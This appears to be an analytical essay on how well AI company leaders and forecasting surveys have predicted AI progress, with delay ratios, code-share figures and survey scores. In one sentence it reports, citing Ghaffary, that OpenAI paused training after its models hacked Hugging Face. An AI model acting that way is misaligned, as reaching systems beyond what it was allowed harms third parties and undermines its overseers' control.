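After underestimating how many people would try ChatGPT, Altman overestimated how quickly AI would change the economy. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that when GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected software businesses to be "up for grabs right away", Asianet Newsable reported. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he said. He was describing how slowly society adapts, though Asianet Newsable took him to mean that AI companies had overestimated their industry's growth. He has kept the forecast but moved it back. In the same conversation he said that many software businesses, though not all, are now up for grabs, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

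In June 2025 Altman warned that entire categories of jobs could vanish, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. On 26 May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". He also said that OpenAI's forecasts overall had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), an account by Commonwealth Bank, which hosted the event.

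Altman was assessing his own forecasts and gave no list of them to check. He also had not withdrawn the warning about jobs. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk to jobs had been real and "it still may" materialise.

OpenAI also reached its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users months late. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since managers often set targets they only half expect to meet.

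Amodei had gone further than Altman in 2025 and warned that half of entry-level jobs could disappear. By mid-2026 he was instead saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will grow to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. The two statements can rest on the same forecast of what AI can do. If the human tenth of each task takes as long as before, each worker can produce ten times as much. If customers then buy ten times as much, no jobs are lost, but if they buy only five times as much, half the jobs disappear. The outcome depends on how much more people buy when work becomes cheaper, which AI companies can't learn by testing their models.

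Leaders also lack direct information about what customers will change. An AI laboratory can measure a new model within days of training it, but it learns about a customer's purchasing rules only when the customer fails to buy. Altman attributed the delay to people who "keep doing the same things", buy from the same companies and want to use their tools as before. In Sydney he said no one had a playbook for rolling out AI across a company while keeping it productive and secure. Many companies also plan by the quarter or the year, while models change every month or two.

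AI company leaders sometimes have to use AI themselves to learn where it can replace a person. Altman let an AI system answer his emails and Slack messages under the label "this is Sam's AI", then went back to answering some of them himself. He concluded that people care about dealing with other people and that many jobs depend on this more than he had thought, which he would not have learned by testing whether the system could write a good reply.

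Some AI products have been adopted quickly, though. Altman called the uptake of AI coding tools one of the fastest serious business adoptions he had ever seen, and in early 2026 Anthropic was growing much faster than it had planned. The speed of adoption probably depends on how much has to change before someone can use the product. A person could try ChatGPT for free in a minute, and a programmer can often start using a new tool without reorganising the rest of the company. Replacing a software supplier or a whole layer of junior staff requires contracts, security checks and new ways of working. Insiders who expect these replacements to happen as quickly as the uptake of ChatGPT or coding tools will overestimate how much will change and how soon.

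### Did their beliefs change, or only their message?

Altman and Amodei may have been saying what suited their companies. In *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, Wolfe relays two explanations for the new tone that the MIT economist David Autor gave the Wall Street Journal. AI company leaders may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected, or they may have realised that saying their product would destroy the economy was bad for business. Wolfe adds that the original warnings may have been hype.

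The timing in May fits Autor's second explanation, because a company about to approach investors, regulators and the public has good reason to stop predicting mass unemployment. When Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a public share sale within weeks. Reuters had reported that OpenAI might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. Anthropic was also preparing a public share sale.

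But the evidence on jobs also gave them reason to change their minds. The Decoder cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. It also cites a study which found that programmers' and writers' troubles began before ChatGPT. Companies' announcements are less reliable. HSBC, Amazon and Commonwealth Bank, which hosted Altman in Sydney, have all said that AI is replacing some of their jobs, but Wolfe points out that executives sometimes blame AI for cuts that have other causes.

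Altman's remarks in August are weak evidence that his beliefs had really changed. Someone who only wanted to sell shares would play down the threat to jobs and keep promising rapid growth. Altman instead said that the economy would adapt more slowly than he had thought, which implies slower sales. OpenAI had also reportedly put off its share sale until 2027 by then, so he had less to gain from pleasing investors that month. But he may have wanted an excuse for falling behind Anthropic, whose revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter while OpenAI's grew by 18%.

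Both explanations can be true. A leader may change his mind because of the evidence and announce it when it helps the company. Warnings about what "could" happen are compatible with almost any later position. Outsiders could tell the explanations apart more easily if leaders had stated beforehand how many jobs of each kind they expected to disappear, and by when.

### Forecasting capability, adoption and effect separately

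Altman's assessment of OpenAI suggests that forecasters should predict what AI can do separately from how it will affect the economy. Use soared when ChatGPT launched even though capability had barely changed, and in the years after GPT-4, capability rose quickly while most of the economy changed little. Schulman told Patel that use would keep growing even if models stopped improving, because people would still be working out how to fit them into their work.

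A forecaster can therefore ask three questions, each with its own data. For bookkeeping, they might look like this:

| Quantity | Question that someone can later judge | Data to start from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | What share of a fixed set of bookkeeping tasks can a model complete? | Repeated tests on the same tasks |
| Adoption | What share of firms use it for bookkeeping every week, and for how much of the work? | Usage records, contracts, surveys that include non-users |
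| Economic effect | How many junior bookkeepers do firms employ? | Payrolls, job advertisements, output per hour |

Suppose her median forecasts are that AI will be able to do 40% of the work, that 30% of firms will use it, and that those firms will hand over half of what it can do. Multiplying the three gives 6% of all bookkeeping. Suppose also that each figure has an 80% interval from half to double its median, and that the errors are independent. Independent errors partly cancel, so the 80% interval for the product runs from the median divided by about 3.3 (2^√3) to the median multiplied by 3.3, or roughly 2% to 20% of the work.

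If she knew the capability figure exactly, two uncertain factors would remain and the divisor would be 2^√2, or about 2.7. Her interval would still run from about 2% to 16%. An AI company's leaders have their greatest advantage in knowledge of the technology, but even perfect knowledge of it would narrow this forecast only slightly. Better models also encourage more firms to adopt them, so errors in the first two figures will tend to point the same way and make the true range wider than in this example.

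The share of work that AI takes over does not alone determine the number of jobs. If AI does 6% of the bookkeeping but customers want about 6.4% more of it, employment stays the same. Estimating that increase requires data on past price cuts and sales, and an AI company has no special access to those data.

Once a product is out, AI companies have an advantage in forecasting its adoption because they can see who uses it, how often and for what. They know much less about firms that haven't signed up, and a forecast of how far AI will spread depends mostly on those firms. Surveys and customers' purchasing plans can provide some of the missing information.

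In Sydney, Altman said that companies needed a little longer to turn AI into measurable gains in productivity and revenue, and that he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking about this a year later. That sets a rough deadline of May 2027, but he did not say how to measure productivity or how large a gain would count.

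## Dated predictions by AI company leaders

Altman's deadline of May 2027 is still ahead, but the dates of several earlier predictions by AI company leaders have passed. A delay ratio shows how early or late each event came by dividing the time it took to arrive by the time the leader predicted. An event promised in six months that arrives in nine has a ratio of 1.5, and an event that arrives early has a ratio below 1. An event that has not happened yet has a minimum ratio, which rises every month. For example, if an event was promised in six months and has not happened after a year, its ratio will be above 2.

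Any delay has to be measured from the leader's first prediction, or someone who keeps postponing would always seem nearly right. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses Altman and Amodei of endlessly hinting that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is near, then quietly moving the deadline. He cites a podcast of August 2023 in which, by his account, Amodei said that AGI would come in two to three years. In March 2025, Amodei predicted models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "two years, three years, maybe four years" (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). If both remarks were about the same thing, his earliest date became 19 months later, and his latest date 31 months later, in the 19 months between them. But they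 may not have been, because a model could fall short of a Nobel laureate and still meet some definitions of AGI.

### Seven predictions

The table below scores seven predictions as of late November 2026. OpenAI's prediction about discoveries and those by Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, use the wording collected by jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong. The prediction by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, is paraphrased from Futurism (2026). Altman's uses the wording in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions.

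| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome | Delay ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | True at Anthropic by September 2026, not shown for the whole industry | 2.3 to 6 at Anthropic, above 3.3 for all code |
| Clinton: AI-powered employees will start work inside big companies | April 2025 | April 2026 | Disputed | At most 1.3 on a generous reading, above 1.5 on a strict one |
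| Altman: AI agents "join the workforce" | January 2025 | December 2025 | Disputed | About 1.1 on a generous reading, above 1.8 on a strict one |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | True by OpenAI's own measurements | About 1 |
| Musk: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | March 2024 | December 2025 | Mostly false | Above 1.5 |
| Zuckerberg: "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | April 2025 | April to October 2026 | Depends on Meta's internal records | Unknown |
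| OpenAI: "more significant discoveries" | November 2025 | 2028 and beyond | AI proofs of major open problems from September 2026 | About 0.4 |

Clinton told Axios that the AI employees would have their own memories, roles and login credentials. A year later, Futurism called his forecast "dead wrong", citing security failures, publicity stunts and a study arguing that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could never be reliable. None of this shows how many companies had given agents an account and a role. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If those agents count as employees, Clinton's own company had AI employees within 16 months of his forecast. But he was predicting a change at large companies in general,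 most of which do not build AI.

AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's prediction as missed. However, by late February 2026, some of Clark's colleagues at Anthropic were directing a model instead of writing code. If that counts as agents joining the workforce, the first ones joined no more than two months late. The delay is longer if Altman meant a clear change in what ordinary companies produce.

In 2025, Musk repeated his claim in a stronger form, saying that AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". jessicata judged the earlier version mostly false but hard to assess, because AI is far better at some tasks than at others. That unevenness has since grown. The blogger Zvi says in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while AI systems remain "remarkably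 bad" at writing.

OpenAI announced its research intern on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration*. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so a stricter judge might say that OpenAI has not yet built such an intern. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also found reason for doubt in OpenAI's own data. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied.

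OpenAI was far too cautious when it predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to validate that result, but Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Discoveries of this kind took about ten months, while OpenAI had expected them to take at least 26.

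### Whose code, and how to count it

Amodei made his prediction about code while answering a question about jobs. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing nearly all of it within a year. He expected programmers to keep making the main decisions for some time, such as what the software should do, how it fits with other code and whether its design is secure. He did not say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it.

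The most favourable evidence comes from his own company. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code, and about 90% of the code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code (code that engineers have accepted into the shared codebase) at more than 80% in May. The latest figure, from Anthropic's prospectus, is that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

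| Code counted | Claude's share | Date | Delay ratio, counting from six months | Delay ratio, counting from three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code for Claude Code | About 90% | January 2026 | At most 1.7 | At most 3.3 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Above 2.3 | Above 4.7 |
| Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% | September 2026 | At most 3 | At most 6 |

The second row assumes that "over 80%" meant less than 90%. If merged code and contributions are roughly the same thing, Anthropic as a whole crossed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction, which is 8 to 12 months after Amodei's later date. The delay could be longer or somewhat shorter because, as Infobae notes, the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. Anthropic also does not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human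 editing.

The definition seems to matter, because the prospectus also reports that in the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. People wrote almost all of the 2024 code, since Claude's share was still in the low single digits before February 2025. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the new total, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe, since engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. An engineer who wrote as much by hand as before would account for only about 2% of the new total. Either Claude's share is well above 90%, or Anthropic measures contributions by something other than the amount of code.

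A high share of AI-written code also doesn't necessarily mean that AI has replaced much human work. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 900, the AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of hers. jessicata rejected line counts as a measure because a simple script can generate any amount of code. She judged the prediction false "in the relevant sense". One commenter replied that lines were still a natural measure of code, but that Amodei probably meant economically useful code, because he was discussing jobs.

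The prediction was much less accurate if he meant programmers in general. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of his company's code, and Fortune reported a similar figure for Salesforce. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from programmers in the United States on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These figures are too old to show where the industry stands now. But if AI still writes less than 90% of all code, the delay ratio had passed 3.3 by November 2026, even if the predicted time is taken as six months.

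The same commenter thought Anthropic might not be the easiest place for the prediction to come true. Companies that build many similar websites or databases write more routine code, which AI handles well. But Anthropic has an unusually strong reason to use its own product. AI tools that slow programmers down can still write most of the code, though Futurism took studies that found such slowdowns as evidence that Amodei's prediction had failed.

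Amodei had also predicted a steep rise. If Claude wrote 3% of Anthropic's code when he spoke, the ratio of Claude's code to human code had to grow about 290-fold to reach nine to one. Doing that in six months would have required the ratio to double every 22 days. Over 18 months, it had to double every nine or ten weeks, which is still very fast. He correctly foresaw that a tiny share would soon become nearly all of the code, but it happened later than he predicted, and the delay was longer than the time he had allowed.

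### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months, a delay ratio between 1 and 3, would have done well.

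Todd published his article two days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, so the September figure partly tests his rule. If the predicted time is taken as six months, 90% of Anthropic's code arrived at a ratio of at most 3, just inside his range, but if it is taken as three months, the ratio was well outside. OpenAI's prediction about significant discoveries also falls outside the range, at the other end.

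Todd's comparison starts from an article he wrote in March 2025. He tested his own and other people's forecasts mainly on scores in mathematics and coding tests, time horizons, AI companies' revenue and mathematical discoveries. AI has advanced quickly on all of these measures, so forecasters who generally expect rapid change will score well whether or not they can tell where change will be slow. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Altman and Amodei had expected more effect on jobs, so the ranking is reversed on that question.

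The comparison also depends on the period. Todd attributes some of his own errors to doubting that AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, which it did. If progress had fallen back to its earlier pace, the same leaders would have looked much too optimistic and the superforecasters much better. Eighteen months of fast progress in a single technology is weak evidence about who would be right after a slowdown.

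Surveys also ask everyone the same question, with a number and a date, whereas leaders choose what to predict in an interview or a blog post. Anyone scoring their remarks has to decide which ones count as predictions and when they came true. The comparison would be fairer if company leaders answered the survey's questions in advance. Surveys did not always underestimate progress, either. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the median forecasts in one survey about progress in 2025 were mostly close, with one clear exception.

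### What distorts the scores

Lists of predictions over-represent memorable claims, and this raises the average delay ratio. jessicata found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but noted that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI soon. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately logs the "loudest" claims. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, a prediction about AI winning a gold medal in a mathematics competition that did not come from a company leader. Even if the five were a random sample, one success would be consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

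Selection alone can make an unbiased leader look too optimistic. Suppose half of a leader's predictions come true early and half late, so that her delay ratios have a median of 1, and 80% of the ratios fall between one third and three, spread evenly around 1 on a logarithmic scale. If journalists remember only the most over-optimistic quarter of her predictions, the median ratio of those will be about 2.7. Forgetting successful predictions has the same effect. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy" at the time.

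A company that judges its own success tends to lower the ratio, because it can choose a definition it has already met. Anthropic's figures differ widely depending on what it counts. Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, but the company said that Claude "led" only 26% of its AI research and development in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Ghaffary adds that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work. Someone scoring a prediction that AI would "do" Anthropic's research could therefore choose 90%, 26% or zero.

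Outside checks would reduce this problem. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that third parties have not verified several of its operating figures. It plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees' access. Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so Naam used little of its data and could not check its claims in the same way.

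Vague wording can move the ratio in either direction, since a generous reader dates the event early and a strict one dates it late or never. Amodei's prediction about nearly all code is almost impossible to refute because he said "may." Stating a probability is better, as he did when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70% or 80% confident about AI at the level of Nobel laureates. One outcome cannot show whether that figure was right, but twenty such predictions would show whether he was well calibrated.

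Leaders can also speed up the events they predict. Amodei can encourage his engineers to use Claude, and OpenAI can give its research intern more chips and staff. A low ratio for such a goal mostly shows that the company managed a project well, and gives little reason to trust the same person's dates for what hospitals or rival companies will do. Leaders can also cause delays. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such a pause makes a prediction come true late, the forecast of what the technology could do may still have been sound.

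Leaders have a financial motive for optimism too. Futurism called executives "desperate PR men" who have an incentive to exaggerate what their products will soon do. Infobae cites the specialist outlet AI News Today, which noted that the 90% figure also serves as advertising, because Anthropic sells the tool that wrote the code. This motive may lead leaders to announce earlier dates, which raises the delay ratio, and then to declare success early, which lowers it.

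Suppose a leader privately expects something in twelve months but publicly predicts it in six. If it comes in twelve, the delay ratio is 2 even though her private forecast was perfect, because the ratio measures her public statements rather than her beliefs. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to interpret her next statement, as long as she exaggerates by the same factor each time. But the factor can change with the audience, so a ratio from public talks about technology would be a poor guide to the revenue figures that a company gives investors.

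### Using a delay ratio on a new prediction

A forecaster should first turn the leader's remark into an event that others can judge, then find similar predictions and calculate their delay ratios, meaning the actual time divided by the predicted time. If a predicted event hasn't happened yet, its ratio so far should count as a minimum. Leaving such predictions out would make the estimated delay too low, because the slowest predictions are the most likely to be unfulfilled. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) provide a useful comparison in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They don't lead AI companies, but they graded forecasts they had published together in one scenario, so their score depends less on which remarks people remember. They first estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later about 75%, which correspond to delay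 ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3.

The next step is to use a range of ratios. Suppose a leader says today that an AI model will pass some test in six months. A forecaster could treat Todd's ratios of 1 to 3 as an 80% interval. If she gives more weight to the extremes among the seven predictions, she might use 0.5 to 6 instead. Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, both intervals have the same median ratio of about 1.7, so her median forecast is ten months in either case. The chances of success by particular dates are very different:

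| Months since the prediction | Chance that it has come true, ratio of 1 to 3 | Chance that it has come true, ratio of 0.5 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 10% | 29% |
| 12 | 63% | 56% |
| 18 | 90% | 71% |
| 36 | Over 99% | 90% |

Multiplying every prediction by 1.7 would hide these differences. The 29% chance that the model will pass the test within six months matters to someone who has to be ready when it does, and the 10% chance that it will take more than three years matters to an investor who would lose money in that case.

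The forecast should also change over time. If the model has not passed after a year, the narrower interval's median moves to about 15 months after the prediction, and the wider interval's median moves to about 22 months. Both figures assume that the event will happen eventually. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will, she should multiply every percentage in the table by 0.8.

For an older prediction, the ratio applies to the whole period from the date the leader made it to the target date. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 29 months later. Todd's range would put the event between March 2028 and January 2033. A forecaster who applied the ratio in November 2026 to only the 16 months left would get November 2030 as the latest date, but would wrongly assume that the first 13 months had gone exactly to plan. OpenAI may well announce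 success at the early end, since it will again judge the result itself. The forecaster should therefore decide now what the automated researcher must be able to do and who will check it.

Ratios for code or test scores are a poor guide to changes in the wider world. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues that people who expected AI to improve quickly were clearly right, but that the economic growth and job losses others expected have yet to appear. In November 2026 Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade", according to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*. Todd's rule would put the latest date between 2036 and 2056, but the rule is based on 18 months of AI progress, and drug development alone takes 10 to 12 years, mostly for testing and regulatory review.

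A drug that enters development now would therefore reach patients between 2036 and 2038 unless AI also shortens the trials. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of the drugmaker Vertex, dismissed such timelines as "complete BS". He said that Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to search 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Those tests are evidence about past AI tools but don't rule out better ones. A forecaster could start with how long earlier treatments took to get from discovery to widespread use, then estimate how much AI would shorten each stage. She would also need to define when a disease counts as a relic, for example after a 90% fall in its death rate.

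## Forecasting surveys: specialists, superforecasters and the public

Forecasting surveys allow a fairer comparison than leaders' scattered remarks because everyone answers the same questions under the same resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened). Superforecasters usually have no special knowledge of the field, so if specialists beat them, the specialists' knowledge probably helped.

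### The Brier score

Researchers often score probabilities with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI model will pass an exam this year. If it passes, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it fails, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. Her overall score is the average over all her questions, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

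Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound bold, her expected score worsens to 0.25. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because anyone can score close to 0 by giving low probabilities to events that almost never happen.

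### Earlier forecasts of AI progress

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared their median answers with what AI could do about six years later and found a Brier score of 0.19. By Levermore's count, AI could do ten of the tasks, close to the nine or so the researchers had expected. Someone who gave every task the same nine-in-32 chance would have scored slightly worse, at 0.22, so the researchers' sense of which tasks would come first helped them only a little. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Levermore judged the outcomes himself and thought the true count could be anywhere from seven to 15. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show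 whether outsiders would have done worse.

Later forecasts often greatly underestimated AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which paid forecasters predicted several such scores. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but the best model reached about 50%.

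The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists directly with superforecasters. Between June and October 2022, 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the chance each group gave to AI results at least as good as those achieved.

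| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A well-calibrated group would average about 50% in such a table over many questions, because half of all results should beat its median forecast. Specialists were closer to 50%, but still well below it.

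Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Specialists did worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. In these examples, specialists expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

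Educated members of the public did far worse, with an average equivalent to the third percentile of participants. But individual specialists and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suited these rules. On the questions asked, taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants.

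### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through X and the site's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, and four fifths of those had done so for five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The respondents were therefore mostly junior people who took rapid progress seriously, and few can have had a company leader's view of the industry.

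The starting scores below include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column divides the actual gain by the gain in the median forecast, so a figure above 1 means AI improved faster than respondents expected.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
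| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. The forecast was close to the reported result, but that result is a little uncertain because it covers five of the seven tasks and nobody had scored some of the strongest models. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

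The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others considered AI companies' behaviour as well as their models' ability. They wrongly expected the companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that the models could help hackers and would attract scrutiny.

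Respondents expected companies to train their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, and scores to rise quickly to about 90%. Epoch AI thought both expectations were reasonable and could not fully explain why scores stopped near 81%. OpenAI later found that many of the problems models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so the benchmark itself may account for part of the shortfall.

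The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate because two opposite errors partly cancelled. The median was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The announcement raised the best known score from 2% to about 25%, as measured by OpenAI itself. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark and later decided the outcome, measured at most 18.7% for the same model. Some respondents therefore started from a score that was too high, although news of o3 still made their forecasts more accurate.

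#### Revenue, risk and public concern

Respondents did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. A few may have confused the run rate with revenue for the whole year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the run rate, two used the year's revenue, and the rest were unclear about which they used.

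The outdated starting figure was a bigger problem. The survey gave it as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the run rate had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced about $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for nearly half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold, while many respondents had reasoned from growth of two- to threefold a year.

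Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as their country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose only to 0.625%. Those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to attract far more attention than they did. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a small round number.

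The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official estimates of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that models could give people with little training meaningful help in making such weapons. OpenAI raised all three estimates, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by saying 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

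#### Confidence and beliefs about the long run

About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, so most people who gave a range were about as confident as they should have been. For revenue, only 58% did.

Questions about the more distant future can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For one question, readers estimated the percentage of entrants in a programming contest that the best AI system would beat. Their intervals were so narrow and so scattered that no single outcome could lie inside more than half of them. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the truth, intervals that contain the truth half the time would need to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it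 90% of the time.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the AI Digest benchmarks no better than people who expected them later. They scored −0.014 on average, and the others scored +0.059. Higher scores were better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

The people expecting early human-level AI tended to predict higher benchmark scores, which probably made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. Part of their disagreement with the others was also about something benchmarks do not measure. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because she doubts that high scores translate into useful work. Accuracy about next year's scores is therefore weak evidence of whose date for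 human-level AI is right. In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no relationship to their estimates of risks by 2100.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger comparison in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of three groups: 339 specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The specialists are 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute pays participants and offers prizes for accuracy, so they have a reason to say what they believe.

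Specialists and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of the comparisons where a higher number clearly meant faster AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than specialists in 26% and more in 4%. The public expected less than specialists in 71%. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 for specialists and 29 for the public. If superforecasters match the specialists' accuracy, they may do so partly by spending more time on their forecasts.

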